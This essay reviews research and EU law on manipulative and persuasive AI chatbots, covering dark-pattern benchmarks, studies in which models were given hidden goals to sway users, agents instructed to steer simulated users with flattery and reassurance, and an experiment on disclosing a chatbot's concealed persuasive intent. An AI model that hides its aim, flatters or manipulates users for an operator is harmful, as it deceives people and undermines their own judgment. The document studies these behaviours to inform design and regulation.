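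The process harm is easier to see. Shoppers thought they were getting advice, and most didn't know that the chatbot was promoting certain books. By Breakey's test, the chatbot manipulated them if it withheld true information that would have put them off. The exception is the group that saw labels, because the researchers had warned them about the promotion.

Users can defend themselves against sponsored recommendations if they know how. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding a request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) removed the effect of sponsorship in all twelve models tested. The paper identifies harmful sponsored products as an exception that remains a concern. The tests measured what models recommend, not what shoppers buy, and a shopper who trusts the assistant has no reason to add the request.

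Noticing manipulation may not be enough to resist it, which is another difficulty for the idea that manipulation works only while it is hidden. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a presentation with a chatbot that had scripted manipulative turns. They could flag anything suspicious, but 80 percent of them flagged none of the manipulative turns. People flagged sycophancy 4 percent of the time and followed the advice that came with it 77 percent of the time. When the chatbot pretended to be human, they flagged it 14 percent of the time but followed its advice almost as often as with sycophancy (73 percent).

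### Counting manipulative patterns

*Dark patterns* are design tricks that steer users against their own interests. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test for them in language models, uses 660 prompts covering six patterns and has other models judge the replies. The 14 models tested, all now several generations old, showed the pattern being tested 48 percent of the time on average, ranging from 30 percent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 61 percent (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B).

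| Pattern | What it means | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text when asked to rephrase or summarise it | 79% |
| User retention | Encouraging a false sense of friendship | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful material on request | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism | Presenting itself as a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Being dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

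The 48 percent average is weak evidence of how often these patterns occur in ordinary use, because Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke them. Two of the categories also don't fit the accounts of manipulation well. A model that writes misinformation at the user's request isn't manipulating that user, and a model that distorts a summary may just be summarising badly. Without these two categories, the average is about 39 percent.

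A later benchmark, *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025), has 401 examples in seven categories of harm. Each example pairs a safe reply with an unsafe one. Finer categories help describe what a model writes, but they can't show whether it manipulates anyone.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both. They ran nine studies at Google DeepMind, in which 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India made decisions about public policy, money or health. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro when it had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Others talked to it when it had the same kind of goal but had been told not to deceive or invent anything. A control group read one-sided information cards.

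How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Results also varied between subjects and countries. A benchmark that counts tactics may therefore rank models differently from one that counts the people they sway. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that counting the people swayed also has a weakness, because it includes people whom the model convinced with good arguments.

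For a designer, how often a model uses manipulative tactics is a separate question from how often those tactics work. If manipulation is wrong because of what it does to people's reasoning, a tactic that fails is still a fault in the product. If only outcomes matter, a model that often flatters users clumsily may be less of a concern than one that rarely flatters them but does it well.

### The operator behind the assistant

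Most of these chatbots ran on general-purpose models that other people use for homework and recipes. The difference was in the instructions from the *operator*, the company or person who sets the model up for its users. Users normally can't see these instructions, so they may trust a chatbot told to argue for a position as much as they trust an ordinary assistant.

The clearest public case is from May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok made out-of-place remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Velez and colleagues use the episode to illustrate a wider fear that a company could change its chatbot's instructions or training to steer what millions of people believe.

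Grok's users could see the remarks, but not why the chatbot was raising the subject or whether anybody wanted it to. This supports the philosophers who say that a hidden purpose is what makes influence manipulative. Subtler remarks might escape notice but may not achieve much, as the eight-week experiment with covert instructions found. However, that experiment tested opinions on one policy, not advice on a decision the user was about to make.

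In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025), researchers told AI agents to lead simulated users towards worse choices, and the agents used flattery, anxiety and reassurance. In one scenario, a user was wondering whether to report unethical behaviour at work. The agent praised the user's father, argued against reporting, and then reassured him with references to Formula 1 and his dog Barnaby. Agents that planned their approach scored lower on measures of manipulation, but users went along with them more. The study shows what models will do for a malicious operator, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how many people would give in.

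### What developers can require of their models

A developer can limit what operators do with its model because it trains the model before any operator writes instructions. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to refer to manipulation or related ideas in public documents about their models. Training can make a difference. GPT-5.2, for example, mostly argued against the conspiracy theories that Costello and colleagues had told it to promote. Kran and colleagues found that models from the same company had similar rates of dark patterns, which they attributed partly to company policy, though shared training data could have the same effect.

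The hard part is deciding what to forbid. A rule against false statements would stop a chatbot from inventing figures but would allow the story about the plane crashes. A rule against trying to change people's minds would stop both, but it would also prohibit tutoring. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system for teaching mathematics would be useless if it didn't try to change what students believe. A rule that models should do whatever the user or operator wants would still let them flatter users and campaign for operators.

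Breakey's conditions suggest a narrower rule. A model could argue for an operator's position if users have good reason to know it is doing so. Otherwise, it would have to mention important evidence on the other side. The drivers' association could then have its campaign assistant but not its "Town Travel Helper". The model would still have to judge what users can reasonably be expected to know, and it often has access only to the operator's instructions, not the page where its words appear.

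### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright, in Article 5. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a 2023 draft of the ban, which required all of the following:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its aim or its effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
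3. Someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to that person, to someone else or to a group.

As Akbulut and colleagues note, the Act as passed still requires significant harm and applies the same threshold to systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

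That threshold excludes most of the cases above. The shopping chatbot hid its purpose and changed the choices of about a third of shoppers, but at worst each of them got the wrong free e-book. A companion that keeps someone talking for another 80 seconds has probably not caused significant harm either, though one that did so every night for a year might have. It would be hard to say that changing sides on the road closure harmed a resident at all.

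The ban is more likely to apply where a chatbot steers people towards losing their savings, refusing medical treatment or hurting themselves. Even then, somebody would have to show that the technique was manipulative and that it caused the decision, which is difficult when each user has a different conversation and may already have been inclined towards that decision. But the draft didn't require proof that the company meant to distort anyone's behaviour, since the effect was enough.

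A high threshold has advantages, because a law against all process harm would need courts to settle a definition that philosophers haven't agreed on, and it might cover every advertisement that plays on emotion. But a high threshold misses small harms to very many people. Akbulut and colleagues give this as a reason for testing models on low-stakes decisions, because slight harm to individuals may add up to serious harm to a society. In an election, for example, a nudge does little harm to any single voter, but the result affects everyone.

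### Is it neutral to say nothing?

Designing a chatbot never to try to change anyone's mind is also a choice with consequences. If a user believes that a vaccine contains a tracking device and the chatbot changes the subject, the user leaves with the same belief. Simon mentions that persuasive AI could help people give up harmful conspiracy theories or quit smoking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the philosopher Marcia Baron, who treats manipulativeness as the vice of influencing others too much. The opposite vice is influencing them too little, such as by withholding helpful advice or letting a drunk guest drive home.

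Some influence is unavoidable, which is a good argument for persuasion but doesn't justify manipulation. Defenders of nudges, which steer people's choices by the way options are presented, sometimes use this point to argue that deliberate influence is harmless. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a man on a crowded underground train who can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but still isn't entitled to shove a rival for the same job out of the door. Similarly, a chatbot has to put some fact first, but its designer can still be at fault for choosing that fact to mislead.

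Many philosophers accept that manipulation can be justified when a lot is at stake and nothing else will work. Persuasion by chatbot will seldom meet the second condition. Facts and evidence were the most persuasive strategy in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study. DebunkBot's method worked about as well when people knew its aim, so the original experiments probably didn't need to present the chatbot as neutral.

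The argument for persuading users is weaker when nobody can say which belief is false. A chatbot that talks someone out of a fear of vaccines is correcting a mistake, but one that talks a resident out of supporting a road closure is taking a side in a dispute about what the town should value. The resident may prefer that the chatbot say nothing about the closure and leave their opinion as it is. The chatbot could also ask whether they want to hear the best case against the closure, and drop the subject if they say no.

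## Does telling users what an AI is trying to do protect them?

EU law requires *identity disclosure*, which means telling users that they are dealing with an AI. It doesn't generally require *intent disclosure*, which means telling them what the system is trying to get them to believe or do, and how. For example, a chatbot that asks whether users want to hear the case against a road closure tells them which side it will argue. Researchers who compared the two kinds of disclosure in 2026 found that identity disclosure made almost no difference to how far a chatbot changed people's views, while intent disclosure roughly halved the effect.

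### What chatbot providers must tell users

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with an AI. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a provider can be any organisation that has a system developed and offers it under its own name, which could include the drivers' association. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

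According to the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the article, people must be told by the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, in a form that is easy to notice and understand. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant" or stating that it "uses LLMs". One prominent notice will usually do, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice or companion apps. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when users ask.

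Providers can skip the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they were dealing with an AI. The Commission interprets this exception narrowly. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a help-desk chatbot open to the public does not. (There is also an exception for some law-enforcement systems.)

The drivers' association's chatbot could therefore comply by opening with "I'm an AI chatbot" and then arguing against the road closure without mentioning its aim. Under the guidelines, AI agents that deal with people on somebody's behalf, for example by negotiating a contract, must also disclose whom they are acting for, but not what that person told them to achieve. A system that complies with Article 50 is still subject to the Act's ban on manipulative techniques, but that ban covers few persuasive chatbots.

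### Naming the sponsor of a political advertisement

The EU regulates political advertising by its purpose. Regulation 2024/900 has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. It requires every political advertisement to carry a prominent label identifying it as political and naming its sponsor and anyone who ultimately controls the sponsor. Where relevant, the label must also name the election, referendum or law at issue and state whether the advertiser targeted particular people. A fuller notice covers matters such as the amount paid and whether the money came from public or private sources.

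The regulation also makes sponsors responsible for the accuracy of the information they supply, and it requires most publishers to keep the notices for seven years. A publisher that can't promptly correct a faulty notice must withdraw the advertisement.

Researchers who have compared the two laws write that this one does not govern AI chatbots. Its definition does cover messages spread "by any means" to influence local votes or regulations, so a lawyer might argue it applies to a chatbot campaigning on a road closure. But a chatbot writes something different for each resident, so there is no single finished text to attach a notice to and file, as there is with a leaflet.

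### Testing the two disclosures

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested both kinds of disclosure on the same chatbot. The experiment ran in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. The 1,500 British participants answered three questions about a policy, talked to the chatbot for two to six rounds, and answered the questions again. The chatbot, built on GPT-5.6 Terra, used facts and evidence to argue for one of 60 policies. It was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

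One group saw no disclosure. A second group saw a card before the chat with the EU's "AI generated" badge, explaining that their conversation partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person". A third group saw the same card with more information:

- a highlighted warning that "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", followed by the position it would argue for
- a statement that it also had instructions not to mention this during the conversation
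- the opening of those instructions, word for word
- a note that it would use facts, evidence, data and expert opinions

Participants had to keep the card open for at least ten seconds. A banner then stayed above and below the chat window. The chatbot's software never received the participant's group assignment, so the chatbot couldn't adapt to the disclosure.

| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label plus intent and instructions |
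|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Banner during the chat | None | "you are chatting with an AI chatbot" | "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" |
| Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Said afterwards that they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed during the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
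| Aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Argued against it in their heads (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Thought it tried to manipulate them (1 to 7) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Found the campaign's approach acceptable (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Thought its sponsor deserved distrust or other penalties (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.8 |

The ratings from 1 to 7 are estimates for somebody who started with a neutral view of the policy, calculated from the published results.

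Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found evidence that the AI label had practically no effect, which is a stronger result than failing to detect one. They had decided in advance to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points as practically none. After adjusting for people's starting views, they estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a plausible range from about 2 points in one direction to about 2 in the other.

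The intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone, after the same adjustment. The plausible range was 4.4 to 9.3 points, or about a third to 70 percent of the chatbot's effect. The estimated reduction appeared on all 60 policies. People who saw the intent disclosure also rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale. They were not significantly angrier, and anger was very low in every group.

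### Why the AI label made no difference

The simplest explanation is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. Almost everyone in the unlabelled group recognised this, and 29.5 percent of them remembered seeing a label that wasn't there. People hadn't overlooked the label, since 98 percent of those who saw only the AI label recalled it.

This can't be the whole explanation, because AI labels also do little when they tell people something new. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message supporting one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. GPT-4o had written every message, but the researchers labeled some as written by an expert AI, labeled others as written by a human policy expert, and left the rest unlabeled. Only 31 percent of people who read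 an unlabeled message thought an AI had written it, compared with nearly 95 percent of those who saw the AI label.

The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label. The AI label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Messages with the human label moved support about 1 point more than those with the AI label, but this could easily have been chance. Older readers seemed to respond less well to the AI label than to the human one. The AI label described the AI as an expert, which may have offset some distrust.

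The same seems to hold in conversation. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. They introduced it either as an AI or as an "expert", and sometimes gave it a more human style. Neither change made a significant difference to how much people's beliefs shifted. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and the other beliefs by about 5. The study was an imperfect test of whether people are more persuaded when they think they're talking to a human, because only 45 percent of the people with the "expert" clearly described it as human afterwards, and 21 percent suspected an AI. Leaving out that 21 percent didn't change the result.

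Some studies have found that an AI label matters. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes experiments in which people judged arguments less persuasive, or liked vaccine messages less, when they thought an AI had written them. Those experiments measured opinions of the message, and people can rate a message poorly and still be persuaded by it. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) measured changes in belief and found that ChatGPT persuaded people more when they thought it was a human expert. Identifying it as ChatGPT made it neither more nor less persuasive.

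An identity label may still be worth having because it protects anyone who would otherwise confide in a machine they took for a person, even if it doesn't affect their politics. The people in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment were also typing into a chat window, whereas someone who gets a phone call from a realistic voice may have no idea that it belongs to an AI. None of these experiments tested that situation.

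### Why disclosing intent worked

Telling users that a chatbot has instructions to change their opinion helps them judge whether its advice is balanced, which they can't do from knowing only that it is an AI. Under the persuasion knowledge model, learning about such instructions is the sort of thing that prompts people to resist. Consistent with this, awareness of persuasion rose more than any other rating, and people reported looking for flaws in the chatbot's arguments and thinking of evidence against them.

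Participants gave those ratings after rating the policy a second time, so some may have noticed that their opinion hadn't changed and concluded that they had argued back. The chat records are better evidence because people wrote their messages before the final rating. Twice as many of those who saw the intent disclosure used phrases such as "I disagree" or "not convinced". But that was still fewer than one person in six, so most of the resistance must have been silent or had another cause.

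People who saw the intent disclosure wrote slightly more messages than those who saw none (3.4 against 3.0), so they didn't resist by leaving. However, everyone had to complete two rounds. Outside an experiment, some people would close the window as soon as they read the card, which would further reduce the campaign's influence, but others might never read it.

The experiment can't show whether an intent disclosure helps people judge claims better, because nearly all of this chatbot's claims were accurate. Some of the people who resisted persuasion may have rejected good reasons (the incredulity error). A study in which the chatbot sometimes made false claims could test whether the warning reduces belief in those claims more than in true ones.

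### Which part of the card mattered?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested all the additional information together, so they can't separate the effect of disclosing the aim from the effects of disclosing the method and the secrecy. The secrecy may have mattered a great deal, because reading that a chatbot has orders to hide its purpose gives people a reason to distrust it that wouldn't apply to a chatbot that argues openly.

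Two earlier results suggest that stating an AI's aim doesn't always reduce persuasion. Neither announcing the aim in Costello and colleagues' work on conspiracy theories nor labeling sponsored books in the shopping experiments made much difference. In both cases, participants weren't told that the system had instructions to hide its aim from them.

The subject could also explain the difference. Whether a conspiracy theory is true is largely a question of fact, and a believer who learns that a piece of evidence is fake may not care who points it out. People judging a policy have to weigh its advantages against its disadvantages, and an advocate for one side will probably leave some of them out. An experiment that varied the subject and each part of the card separately would show which explanation is right.

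Naming a sponsor may not be enough either. The conversation was presented to all three groups as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy", yet the first two still moved by about 13 points. A real name might have more effect, since residents know what a drivers' association wants, but the experiment gives little reason to think it could replace a plain statement of the chatbot's aim.

### Repeated warnings and false ones

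The participants who saw the intent disclosure did so once, in a paid study, and even then only 79 percent of them recalled it correctly. People who see the same disclosure every day may stop reading it, a problem the European Commission calls "banner blindness".

A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. After subtracting the 1.4 percent of the AI-label group who remembered an intent disclosure they hadn't seen, the card raised recall by 77.7 percentage points. If it affected only people who remembered it, its effect on them was

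6.66 ÷ 0.777 ≈ 8.6 points

where 6.66 is the average reduction in this analysis. If only 30 percent of regular users still took in the card after a month, the average reduction would be about 2.6 points (0.30 × 8.6), and the chatbot would keep most of its influence. The calculation also assumes that the card would work equally well on anyone who noticed it, which may not be true of people who had seen it many times.

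An operator could also lie. If the drivers' association promised "balanced information about the closure" on its card, residents might be less careful than if they had seen no card. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that intent disclosures should be binding and open to audit. The political advertising rules offer a model. A regulator could require operators to file their chatbots' instructions, hold them responsible for the filing's accuracy, and test whether the live chatbot behaves accordingly. The tests are needed because a company could train a chatbot to favour one side, and the bias would not appear in its instructions.

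### The half that remains

People who knew exactly what the chatbot was trying to do still moved 6.3 points towards its position. Professional canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments moved people about as far (6.9 points), although on different policies.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the disclosure's purpose. A disclosure meant to stop AI from influencing politics is at best half effective. But if the purpose is to let people decide how to treat an argument, some of them should still be persuaded, because some of the arguments are good. The card also gives people reason to expect omissions, so Breakey's conditions for rational manipulation would no longer all apply.

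A selective statistic can mislead even users who know something is missing, if they can't see the rest of the figures. Disclosure works best when users can easily check other sources. Nobody has measured how long its protection lasts, and people may remember the statistic but forget the warning.

### What honesty costs a public campaign

A health service might use the same kind of chatbot to encourage flu vaccination. If an intent disclosure halved the chatbot's effect, fewer people would get vaccinated, and the service might also lose some public goodwill. The loss of goodwill in the experiment was small. People who saw the full card still rated the campaign's approach slightly acceptable, at 4.5 on a scale where 4 is neutral.

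Disclosure might reduce an honest campaign's persuasive effect by less than that. The card in the experiment revealed an instruction to deceive, which a health service has no need to give. Vaccination also involves more questions of fact than most of the 60 policies did, so the results on conspiracy theories may be a better guide. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots reduce such beliefs "despite being perceived as AI", so disclosing that a chatbot is an AI at least doesn't prevent it from working.

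Warnings can also damage trust in AI more widely. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who read a strong warning about a chatbot's political bias found it less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations. They were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again (by 0.20) and trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less (by 0.10). A warning about one partisan chatbot could therefore make people less receptive to a fair one.

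This loss of persuasive effect is a reason to make intent disclosure compulsory. If disclosure were voluntary, a campaign that disclosed its intent could expect to move people by about 6 points and one that hid it by about 13, so campaigns would have an incentive to hide their intent. A compulsory rule would remove that incentive, at least among operators who obeyed it. The political advertising rules already exempt official information that isn't designed to influence votes or legislation. A similar exemption would cover a chatbot that explains how to book a vaccination, but it would be harder to justify for one that tries to persuade people to get vaccinated.

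### A disclosure for the drivers' association

The evidence supports a short card before the first message and a banner that stays visible during the chat. The wording below is invented.

| Part | Example | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and sponsor | "This AI chatbot works for the Drivers' Association." | Article 50 requires the first point, and political advertisements must carry the second |
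| Aim | "It has instructions to persuade you to oppose closing the city centre to cars." | Closest to the warning on the card that halved persuasion |
| Method | "It will give you facts that support this view and may leave out facts that don't." | The tested card described the use of facts; the warning about omissions is untested |
| Instructions | A link to the full text | Lets journalists and regulators check the other statements |
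| Banner | "AI chatbot arguing against the closure" | Reminds people of the aim while they read the arguments |

The stated aim should be specific. "This chatbot may try to influence you" could apply to any chatbot and doesn't tell residents which claims to check. Moving the instructions behind a link shortens the card, but participants in the experiment saw those instructions, so a designer should test whether the shorter version works as well.

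The card needs to appear before the chatbot makes any arguments, while residents can still decide whether to have the conversation. The banner belongs near the box where they type. On the phone, the chatbot would have to state its sponsor and aim at the start. If a resident asks whether it is trying to persuade them, it should say yes, so the operator must not instruct it to hide this.

To help the warning stay effective for longer, designers could show returning users only the banner and bring back the full card when the chatbot's aim changes or after a long break. They should also reserve the warning for chatbots that promote a position. If every assistant that helps with recipes and homework showed it, residents would have learned to ignore it by the time they used the drivers' association's chatbot.
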